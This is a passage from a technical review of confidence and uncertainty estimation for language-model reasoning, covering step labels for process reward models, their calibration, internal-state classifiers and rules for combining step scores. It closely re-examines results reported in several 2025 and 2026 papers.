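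Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC fell even more on the same set, from 0.860 to 0.774, but this drop is less certain. With a trace, Llama answered 97.7% of the 1,172 questions correctly, so the 0.774 is based on about 27 errors and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.86. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, its AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.761, well beyond what chance would explain. Reasoning also changes which errors remain. If it corrects the easy ones, the rest are harder to detect, so part of the fall may come from the questions and not from the saturated probabilities.

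The broader experiment gave weaker results. Cheng and colleagues tested 768 set-ups, combining eight detection methods, four models, three ways of prompting for a trace, four datasets and two ways of grading answers. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. This is a modest tendency, since about half would fall by chance if traces made no difference on average. The count also doesn't reflect how large each fall was.

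AUROC fell in 64 of 96 set-ups for perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of the tokens, and in 48 of 96 for EigenScore, which compares the model's internal representations of several samples. This fits the explanation above, since sampling should keep the information that a single response loses. Perplexity's results depended heavily on how the researchers graded answers. Its AUROC fell in 41 of 48 set-ups when they graded by matching text, but in only 23 of 48 when they graded by meaning. The decline is therefore much clearer on multiple-choice questions, where the grading is unambiguous, than on free-text answers.

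A trace can similarly distort a model's stated confidence. In the example about Matthau's first film, a model that had to reason step by step cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty in a wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. This trace supported the answer without considering alternatives, unlike the traces that helped in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

#### Scoring the whole trace

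If the uncertainty lies in the trace, a score should include the trace's own probability. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, do this with a score for choosing among several sampled responses:

score = log P(trace | question) + log P(answer | question, trace, instruction).

They call the first term "reasoning confidence" and the second "answer confidence". To compute answer confidence, they add an instruction after the trace to give the final answer, then take the model's probability for the answer that the trace contains.

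The first term sums over all the tokens, so it penalizes length. At a probability of 0.95 per token, 200 extra tokens lower the score by 10.3, while reducing the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.6. The choice between two responses therefore depends mostly on the trace, and often on which trace is shorter. Leang and colleagues regard the length penalty as an advantage because long traces are often unproductive, and they report similar results when they average over the tokens instead.

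On 500 MATH problems, they divided six responses per problem from Llama-3.1-8B at the median of each term.

| | Low reasoning confidence | High reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High answer confidence | 39.0% correct | 71.7% correct |
| Low answer confidence | 31.6% correct | 62.2% correct |

Accuracy is 31 to 33 points higher when reasoning confidence is high, but only 7 to 10 points higher when answer confidence is high. This would be expected if the trace has already determined the answer. But the table pools all the problems, and easy ones tend to have short solutions, so part of the difference may come from differences between problems rather than between responses to the same problem.

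The selection results test this directly because they compare responses to the same problem. The "best possible" column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the six responses was right.

| Model and benchmark | Average response | Majority vote | PiCSAR | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 49.4% | 47.8% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 54.2% | 54.2% | 59.4% | 80.1% |
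| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 84.0% |

In the first row, PiCSAR achieved about half of the possible improvement over picking a response at random. It achieved a fifth on GPQA-Diamond and about 5% on MATH. The score clearly contains some information about which response is right, but the amount varies widely, and the best result comes from an exam with only 30 problems.

Leang and colleagues also regressed correctness on answer confidence and found a positive relation for every Qwen and Llama model they tested. For Qwen3-14B, each increase of 1 in the log-probability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.07. An increase of 1 is a large change, such as from a probability of 0.37 to 1, and after a trace most answers already have a probability near 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by only 1.07, which would raise a 70% chance of being right to 71%.

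In a last test, a different and often smaller model computed the answer confidence for traces written by Llama-3.1-70B, and the accuracy of the selected answers hardly changed. Leang and colleagues infer that answer confidence measures how well the trace supports the answer, regardless of which model computes it. The result could also mean that the second term rarely affects which answer is selected. Both interpretations fit the saturation effect, since any competent model given "14 − 7 = 7 rolls" will predict 7 as the final answer, even when the 14 should have been 16.

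## Scores for single reasoning steps

Researchers can check answer scores against an answer key, but to check step scores they first need a label for each step. A person or a stronger model can label the step, or researchers can have a model finish the solution from that step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. These labels often disagree, so a step score can look accurate against one kind of label and inaccurate against another.

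### Where step labels come from

People can judge directly whether a step is valid, but their labels are slow and expensive to collect. The best-known set of these labels, PRM800K, covers the steps of GPT-4's solutions to problems from the MATH dataset.

Having a stronger model judge the steps is cheaper than having people label them. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the reference answers and had it judge 17,067 steps from PRM800K. It agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of them. On 193 steps from ProofNet, a set of university-level mathematics problems, it agreed on 87.1%. About 15% of the ProofNet steps in their main experiment were wrong. If the 193 steps were typical, calling every step right would give about 85% agreement, so the model's judgments on ProofNet may be hardly better than that.

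The cheapest way to label a reasoning step doesn't require a judge. A model completes the solution several times from the end of that step, for example eight times. The soft label is the share of these completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label, which *SCAN* (2025) and many others use, counts the step as right if at least one completion reaches the correct answer.

Suppose a model makes the usual mistake on the baker problem but then notices it.

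| Step | Person judging the step alone | Label for the solution so far | Continuations that succeed | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls | right | right | 5 of 8 | right |
| 2. 36 − 20 = 14 remain | wrong | wrong | 1 of 8 | right |
| 3. But 14 + 20 is only 34, so 16 remain | right | wrong | 8 of 8 | right |
| 4. Half of 16 is 8, which leaves 8 | right | wrong | 8 of 8 | right |

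The third column follows *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which labels the whole solution up to each step. A solution with an error stays wrong however it continues, so steps 3 and 4 count as wrong even though they repair the error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only the position of the first error, because it is unclear what a correct step means after that. The hard label marks all four steps correct, because one continuation after step 2 also corrected the mistake.

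Hard labels depend a lot on luck. If a continuation from step 2 has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, so the false step will count as right more often than not. On hard problems, correct steps often count as wrong. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time even after a correct step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) therefore divides the share of successful continuations after each step by the share at the start. On the hard problem, this ratio stays near 1 after a correct step. On the baker problem, step 2 lowers the share from 0.6 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.17.

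Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. The researchers then used another model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement to at most 71%. They regard the disagreement as noise because the validity of a step shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution. They are right about validity, but someone deciding whether to let a particular model carry on needs to know that model's chance of success.

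The choice of label also determines what a process reward model learns. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on each kind of label and gave them two tests. In the first, ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. In the second test, the model picks one of eight responses to a question and is scored only on whether that response's final answer is correct.

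| Source of training labels | Labelled solutions | F1 for finding the first error | Correct answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The models' order reverses between the two tests. The model trained on human labels, which mark whether a step is valid, was best at finding invalid steps, but the one trained on continuation labels, which mark whether a step leads to a correct answer, was best at picking correct answers. The differences in the last column are only a point, though, and a simple majority vote got 66.2%.

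Continuation labels fell furthest behind human labels on hard problems. The model trained on continuation labels recognised 91% of flawless solutions on GSM8K but only 41% on olympiad problems, where the model trained on human labels recognised 87%. One would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems had been labelled as incorrect because the continuations failed. Zhang and colleagues removed about 60% of the data when they kept only the solutions for which the stronger model and the continuations agreed on where the error was.

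### Do process reward models overestimate success?

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether a process reward model's score can be used as the chance of eventual success. They define the success probability of a partial solution as

p = P(the model eventually gives the correct answer | question, steps 1 to t).

To estimate p, they had the model that wrote the steps continue eight times from each point. They compared the share of continuations that reached a correct final answer with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that Zhang and colleagues released. p is therefore the probability that the final answer is correct, not that the step is valid. Six models wrote solutions to 500 MATH problems and to the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table shows errors before and after correction.

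| Model writing the solution | ECE, MATH | Brier, MATH | ECE, AIME | Brier, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.289 → 0.072 |
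| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.414 → 0.069 |

Before correction, scores that were too high accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH and at least 96% on AIME. The process reward model's scores may still have been accurate about whether the steps were valid, which is what Zhang and colleagues built it to judge. They explicitly distinguish this from predicting success. The first few steps of an AIME solution can all be valid, and so merit scores near 1, even if the model writing it has almost no chance of reaching the correct answer.

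These Brier scores aren't comparable with those for whole answers, because the outcome here is a share of eight continuations rather than 0 or 1. Chance variation in that share adds at most 0.031 to the expected squared error of a perfect score.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues used quantile regression to fine-tune the process reward model on 500 other MATH problems. The corrected model predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For quantile β, the penalty is β times the error if the prediction is too low and 1 − β times the error if it is too high. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high and 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. The model therefore learns a cautious estimate, and the true probability should fall below it only about one time in ten. The table uses the 50% prediction.

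The improvement is large, but Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so always predicting 0 would do about as well there as the corrected score. Park and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the corrected scores separate promising partial solutions from hopeless ones.

ReasonEval, another process reward model that Park and colleagues tested, was fairly well calibrated from the start but poor at selecting answers. When it chose among 64 responses from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 53.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 67.3% for a single response picked at random. The poorly calibrated Qwen model chose correctly 82.4% of the time.

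Calibration matters more for deciding how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. If the score is 0.99 but the true probability is 0.2, this formula gives one attempt when 21 are needed. Using the uncorrected score for the bare question, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per MATH problem and got 22.8% right. Using the cautious corrected score, it made 41 attempts on average and got 46.2% right, close to the 47.6% it got by always making 64 attempts.

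### The chance of success depends on who finishes

The uncorrected score gave the same recommended number of attempts for all six models, although their accuracy on MATH ranged from 23% to 80%. The process reward model is given the question and the steps but not which model will continue the reasoning, so the score could not account for the differences between them.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from ordinary prediction error. Let r be the score, q₁ the success probability when the model that produced the training labels finishes the solution, and q₂ the probability when the model actually in use finishes it. Then

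r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

They call the first difference PRM uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty, where the "policy" is the model that writes the solution. Suppose the baker's first step gets a score of 0.70. The strong model used to produce the labels would succeed from there 65% of the time, but the small model in use succeeds 30% of the time. Of the total error of 0.40, 0.05 comes from the process reward model and 0.35 from the change of model. More training data of the same kind could remove the 0.05 but not the 0.35. "Uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name for the second part, because it is a gap between two fixed probabilities and predictably makes scores too high for weaker models.

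Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on questions about images and tested its scores for partial solutions. When the model that had produced its training labels also finished the solutions, the errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. When a weak model with 2 billion parameters instead finished each partial solution 16 times, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so on MathVision, a harder set absent from the training data. The familiar problems give clearer evidence of the effect of switching models, because the process reward model's own errors probably also contribute on MathVision.

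Their remedy, BayesianPRM, trains several scorers, gives more weight to those that fit held-out labels, and then shifts weight towards the lower scores. On four image benchmarks, with scores again treated as predictions of success, it lowered the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. Overestimates still made up 85% of the squared error. The shift also does not depend on which model will finish the solution, so a setting that suits a weak model will make scores too low for a strong one.

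A published calibration figure for success therefore applies only to the pair of models used, one to score the step and one to finish the solution. A figure for validity doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution.

### Reading a model's internal states

Ni and colleagues tested their scores against the validity of reasoning steps. Their uncertainty head is a small classifier, with fewer than 10 million parameters, that uses signals from a language model as it generates text, without changing the model. For each token, the classifier takes the model's attention to the one to three preceding tokens and the raw scores of the most likely next tokens. It processes these in a few transformer layers, averages the result over the tokens in a step, and estimates how likely the step is to be wrong.

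For training, Qwen3-8B wrote three traces for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, and a judge labelled every step. In one version the judge was DeepSeek-R1, and in the other it was Qwen3-8B itself. Ni and colleagues describe the second version as self-supervised and write that the method needs no verifiable final answers. But both judges saw the reference answer for each problem, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work without reference answers.

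DeepSeek-R1 labeled each test step as valid or invalid. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting invalid steps. A score no better than chance would have an area about equal to the share of steps that are invalid. Sequence probability is the standard score based on the probabilities of a step's tokens.

| Test set | Useless score | Sequence probability | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | Head, labels from Qwen3-8B |
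|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.221 | 0.531 | 0.465 | 0.529 |
| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.106 | 0.702 | 0.616 | 0.594 |
| ProofNet | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.310 | 0.243 | 0.260 |
| Trip planning | 0.524 | 0.578 | 0.711 | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| Meeting planning | 0.588 | 0.655 | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.779 |
| Calendar planning | 0.486 | 0.483 | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| StrategyQA | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.334 | 0.395 | 0.394 |
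| ScienceQA | 0.125 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.361 | 0.404 |

In mathematics, the process reward model did better on average, scoring 0.514 against 0.441 and 0.461 for the two heads. Outside mathematics, the heads led by only about 0.02, even though they too had trained only on mathematics. They did better in planning and on StrategyQA but worse on ScienceQA, where a different process reward model reached 0.518. The heads came close to their competitors everywhere despite being several hundred times smaller.

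The first head's good results are unlikely to be due only to the same judge labelling its training and test data. The second head trained on Qwen3-8B's labels and had a slightly higher average over all eight sets (0.559 against 0.551).

Plain token probabilities were much weaker, and on StrategyQA and calendar planning they did no better than chance. Methods that sampled ten alternatives for each step were hardly better on average, so extracting the useful information in the internal states seems to require training.

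Ni and colleagues also used logistic regression to combine a head with a process reward model. On all three mathematical datasets, the combination raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.008 to 0.061 over the process reward model alone, so the errors of the two scores overlap only partly.

Detecting wrong steps helped less with choosing right answers. Using the DeepSeek-labelled head to choose one of ten traces for each StrategyQA question raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.6%, although at least one of the ten traces had the right answer for 98.3% of questions.

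### Trusting the steps that correct solutions share

Many commercial models reveal neither internal states nor token probabilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, use only the text of the traces. They sample 20 traces for a question, keep those with the correct final answer, and trust a step more if it resembles steps in the solutions they kept. In the simplest version, the confidence of step t is

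c(t) = average over correct solutions S of [the highest similarity between t and any step in S].

Sentence embeddings or an entailment model can measure the similarity. One variant averages the similarities within each solution instead of taking the highest. A more complex version turns each trace into a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them, then trains a small network to predict which parts belong to the structure that correct solutions share.

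This method can give low confidence to a correct step that few solutions use. Suppose nine of ten correct solutions to the baker problem compute 36 − 20 = 16 and halve it. The tenth halves both numbers first (half of 36 is 18, half of 20 is 10) and then computes 18 − 10 = 8. If similarity is 1 for steps with the same content and 0 otherwise, "3 × 12 = 36" gets a confidence of 1, but "half of 36 is 18" gets only 0.1 because it matches only its own solution. The false step "36 − 20 = 14" gets 0. The unusual step scores higher than the false one, but any sensible cutoff would reject both.

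Liu and colleagues write that a creative valid step can score highly if it appears in at least one correct solution. The formula doesn't support this, since it averages over all correct solutions.

With a real similarity measure, a false step may even outscore the valid but unusual one. "36 − 20 = 14" differs from the correct step by one digit, so their embeddings are probably very close. This could explain why the version that uses embeddings and takes the highest similarity had an AUROC below 0.5 in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Entailment suits the task better because a sentence with 14 doesn't entail one with 16.

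They also checked how many of the 20% of steps with the lowest confidence from the graph version were correct. They report 14.8% to 21.6%, which would mean that the method rarely rejects valid steps. But these figures don't fit their main results. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH, 63.6% of the steps left after removing the least confident 20% were correct. With a score that was at chance level, the figure was 62.3%, so about 62% of all steps must have been correct. For accuracy to rise so little, more than half of the removed steps must have been correct, not the 18.7% they report. The method probably rejects far more valid steps on hard problems than the reported rates suggest.

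These tests measured how well the scores predicted whether each step was valid, as judged by GPT-4o with the correct answer in view. The graph version's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.79 on GSM8K, 0.65 to 0.81 on MoreHopQA, a multi-hop question set, and 0.58 to 0.69 on MATH. Against the human labels in PRM800K, the simple version with averaged entailment did best, with an AUROC of 0.818, while the graph version had 0.656. In a smaller check, people located the error in 50 wrong MoreHopQA traces from each of two models. The step they identified was also the one with the lowest confidence in 60% of traces for Phi-4-reasoning and 80% for the DeepSeek model.

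A more basic limit of the simple version is that it needs correct solutions to the same question. Anyone who can identify those already knows whether each answer is right, so the simple version can only help locate the error. The graph version needs the answer key only for training. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the key with the majority answer. On MoreHopQA, this lowered the graph version's AUROC from 0.808 to 0.784 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose majority answers were often wrong.

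### Confidence in each piece of evidence

The steps in answering a multi-hop question are often facts that a grader can check one by one. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), models wrote each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, with its own confidence, before answering. One question asks whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The reference evidence includes the triplet (Akira Kurosawa, year of first Academy Award, 1951). A model that puts Kurosawa's first award in 1980 will still answer correctly, because Tarantino's came in 1994.

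The study compared five ways of getting confidence scores on 1,000 Japanese questions. Each score estimates the probability that a triplet matches the reference evidence, and GPT-4.1 judged whether it did. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the triplets.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.095 | not available | not available |
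| Share of ten samples containing the triplet | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Stated number | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Stated number after free reasoning | 0.305 | 0.295 | 0.500 |
| Stated in words | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.491 |
| One stated number for all the evidence | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |

The table doesn't support Ishii and colleagues' claim that the finer scale improved calibration. Stated confidence was about as badly calibrated for single triplets as for all the evidence together. The improvement came from using samples or token probabilities instead of asking the model how confident it was.

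The finer scale did help find correct answers with faulty evidence. Each response was scored by its lowest triplet confidence, and the AUROC measures how well that score separated correct answers with sound evidence from those with at least one false triplet. With the sample shares, the AUROC was 0.74 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.69 for Llama-4-Maverick and 0.84 for Phi-4. The agreement score for the final answer reached only 0.59, 0.53 and 0.65, but it could hardly do well here, since every answer in the comparison is correct.

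Asking for evidence also changed how well the models' confidence in their final answers matched whether those answers were correct. Compared with asking for the answer alone, it lowered ECE from 0.23 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.42 to 0.24 for Llama-4-Maverick, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.16 for Phi-4.

Some false triplets appeared in all ten samples, giving them a confidence of 1. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 of these. In 49%, the model got a number or date slightly wrong, such as 1873 for 1871, and in 38% it confused similar names or entities. They also examined 90 correct triplets with low confidence. In 27%, the samples were split between several plausible answers, such as a country and a city for someone's birthplace. In another 11%, the samples differed only in wording, such as giving an age rating as "18+" or as "CERO D", a Japanese rating label.

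## Combining step scores into one score for the answer

A user who has to accept or reject an answer needs one score for the whole answer, not a score for each step. Researchers have used simple rules, such as multiplication, to combine step scores, and have also examined how confidence changes from one step to the next.

### Product, minimum, mean and last step

Suppose a trace has eight steps that each score 0.95. The last column shows what happens if one of those scores drops to 0.5.

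| Rule | All eight at 0.95 | One lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 (0.50 if the last step is the low one) |

The product of the step scores is the chance that all eight steps are valid, provided that each score is the chance that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are. If the scores are separate estimates, multiplying them is correct only when errors are independent. Suppose the only risk is a misread question, which has a probability of 0.05 and would make all eight steps invalid. The chance that every step is valid is then 0.95, so the lowest score is right and the product, about 0.66, is far too low. When errors don't always occur together, the lowest score is too high.

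Real errors seem to lie between these extremes. Mavi and colleagues tested a model on CoQA, a set of conversations averaging 13.5 questions each, and it answered 81.2% of the questions correctly. If errors were independent, the model would have made no mistakes in about 0.812^13.5 = 6% of the conversations, but it made none in 16.1%. Differences in conversation length explain part of the gap, but errors probably also cluster.

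The mean estimates the share of valid steps, not whether all of them are valid. Good steps can offset a bad one, which rarely makes sense in arithmetic. In a trace of 100 steps, a single step with a score of 0 hardly changes the mean.

Using only the last step's score makes sense if that score already reflects everything before it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is true of process reward models trained on continuations, whose scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. In the earlier baker example, where the model corrects its own mistake, the number of successful continuations out of eight was 5, 1, 8 and 8 after the four steps. The answer is correct, but the product of these shares is 0.08 and the minimum is 0.13, while the last step's share is 1. When Zhang and colleagues used process reward models to pick one of eight responses, the last step's score worked best for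 models trained on continuations, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on judgments of validity.

Taking the lowest step score can also amount to taking the last step's score, without anyone noticing. For several publicly available process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were often scoring the answer more than the reasoning.

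The product penalizes long traces, just as it does with token probabilities. The same solution scores 0.81 if the model writes it as four steps and 0.66 if it writes it as eight. Deleting any step with a score below 1 raises the product, even if the argument needs that step. The geometric mean largely avoids this. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) found that deleting steps changed the selected response more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark.

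However, the product's length penalty can help it predict correct answers, because wrong traces tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, though the lengths overlapped a lot. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on 500 MATH problems for eight models. Researchers should therefore check that a combined step score predicts correct answers better than trace length does before they attribute its success to the steps.

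In practice, the choice of rule often matters little. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared using the last step's score with using the product of all step scores to pick one of eight responses, and the average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point for the three models reported. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum did poorly. For questions about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best. The choice matters more for raw rewards, which can be negative, because two bad steps with rewards of −2 and −3 would have a product of +6. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the minimum for raw rewards and the product for probabilities.

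### Entropy after each step

All of these rules except the last-step rule ignore the order of the steps. Zhao, whose four formulas for converting log-probabilities appeared above, tested whether the order contains useful information. After each step of a trace, the model completes the solution five times, and the entropy of the five answers measures how uncertain the outcome still is:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

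where p(a) is the share of completions that end in answer a. Entropy is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ. Zhao calls a trace monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

A monotone trace can still be wrong. After step 1 of the baker's faulty trace, the five completions might end in 8, 8, 8, 7 and 6, for an entropy of 0.95. After the false step 2, four might end in 7 and one in 8, for an entropy of 0.50. After step 3, all five might end in 7, for an entropy of 0. The entropy would fall at every step as the completions converged on 7, the wrong answer.

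Zhao first ran a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems. Monotone traces were right 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%. The total fall in entropy from first to last step had almost no correlation with correctness (rank correlation −0.06). The fall averaged 0.59 for correct traces and 0.68 for wrong ones. Zhao attributes this to traces that converge quickly on a wrong answer. Another likely reason is that entropy on an easy question starts low and has little room to fall.

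Zhao then ran all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set and 500 MATH problems, and repeated the pilot with Mistral-7B. The AUROCs in the table can be calculated from the reported counts.

| Run | Overall accuracy | Monotone traces | Monotone: correct | Others: correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K pilot | 63.0% | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 0.59 |
| Qwen, full GSM8K | 89.5% | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 0.63 |
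| Qwen, MATH | 39.4% | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 51.3% | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% | 0.67 |

The AUROCs are almost the same on the full GSM8K set and MATH, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups is 11.5 points on GSM8K and 33.3 points on MATH. Zhao describes the effect as stronger on MATH. However, when a model gets nearly everything right, even the worse group has high accuracy, so the difference between the groups has to be small.

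Counting the rises helps somewhat on MATH, the harder set. Traces with no rise were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 43.4% for one rise, 24.2% for two and 9.7% for three or more. The count has an AUROC of about 0.72 on MATH and 0.65 on the full GSM8K set. Among pilot traces with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise added no predictive power.

#### Comparison with cheaper scores

Zhao also compared entropy with scores that take less compute on the pilot problems, keeping the 73.7% of answers that each score ranked highest. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the error rate over all possible fractions of answers kept, so a smaller area is better.

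| Score | Accuracy of the answers kept | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone entropy | 68.8% | 0.311 |
| Trace length, shorter first | 65.6% | 0.310 |
| Entropy after the last step | 65.2% | 0.313 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is right | 63.3% | 0.395 |
| Stated confidence | 62.4% | 0.368 |
| Total fall in entropy | 62.4% | 0.408 |

The second column favours monotone entropy because 73.7% is exactly the share of traces that were monotone. Over all cutoffs, trace length did just as well and needs no extra computation. Entropy has more chances to rise in a longer trace, but length doesn't fully explain the link between monotone entropy and correctness. The correlation only fell from 0.200 to 0.179 after Zhao adjusted for the number of steps. Among questions with the same level of agreement between three samples, monotone traces were also right more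 often than other traces, by 18 to 24 points.

Agreement between full samples did better than the entropy method. With three full samples per question, keeping the 73.7% of majority answers with the highest agreement gave 70.6% accuracy and used 831 tokens per question. The entropy method gave 68.8% accuracy and used about 1,500 tokens, by Zhao's estimate. Part of agreement's lead comes from the majority vote itself, which raised accuracy from 63.0% to 66.0% before any answers were withheld. But anyone with enough compute to sample after every step could take three full samples instead, and would have gotten higher accuracy in this comparison.

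#### Two oddities in the results

Zhao reports that the ECE of token-probability confidence rises monotonically with step depth, but also gives a rank correlation of only 0.27 (p = 0.45) between the two. In the appendix, the ECEs for the first eight steps are 0.186, 0.186, 0.190, 0.218, 0.222, 0.232, 0.256 and 0.312. These values never fall, so their rank correlation with depth is 0.99. A correlation of 0.27 with that p-value fits ten positions rather than eight. The calculation may have included two deeper positions that Zhao left out elsewhere because fewer than ten traces reached them, but Zhao doesn't explain this in the appendix, which also has two different counts, 42 and 25, for the traces that reached the eighth step.

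The rise in ECE is probably real, but it may reflect which traces reach the later steps rather than confidence getting worse as a trace goes on. Confidence stayed near 0.81 at every depth, so ECE is roughly 0.81 minus accuracy. An ECE of 0.186 implies an accuracy of about 62%, and 0.312 implies about 50%. Only long traces have an eighth step, and long traces are wrong more often. Comparing the same traces at each depth would show whether calibration changes during a trace.

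The pilot's accuracy is also oddly low, at 63.0% compared with 89.5% for the same model on the full set. A random sample of 300 would typically score within about 2 points of the full set. Zhao reran the pilot with three other random seeds and got higher accuracy, but gives no cause. A change in the prompt or in how the program extracted answers could explain the low accuracy, since Zhao mentions that leaving out the model's chat format lowers accuracy to about 38%. In the three reruns, monotone traces were ahead by 9.1 points on average, close to the 11.5 points in the full run. The full run is therefore a better guide than the pilot's 21.9 points, which Zhao puts first.

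### Scoring each step or the whole response

Mavi and colleagues used several scorers to compare scoring a whole response with scoring each step. When they scored steps, they used the worst step's score for the response. (Their formula takes the minimum, but their scores are probabilities of error, so the worst step has the highest score.) The table gives the AUROC for final answers on GSM8K and for whole conversations on CoQA. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.

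| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, stepwise | CoQA, whole | CoQA, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.560 | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.2-11B as judge | 0.590 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.895 | 0.662 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Trained regression model | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Self-certainty | 0.658 | 0.342 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.605 | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

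Stepwise scoring won every comparison on CoQA but only three of six on GSM8K, one of them by 0.003. Much of this difference is probably due to how the tasks define success. A CoQA conversation counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct, so the worst step determines the result, whereas a GSM8K answer can be right despite a flawed step.

GPT-4.1-mini did much better when scoring GSM8K responses whole than step by step, perhaps because it can solve such problems itself and compare the answers. Self-certainty's stepwise result on GSM8K is worse than chance. Mavi and colleagues attribute this to the calculator output inserted between steps. A sign error is also possible, because reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.658, the same as for whole responses.

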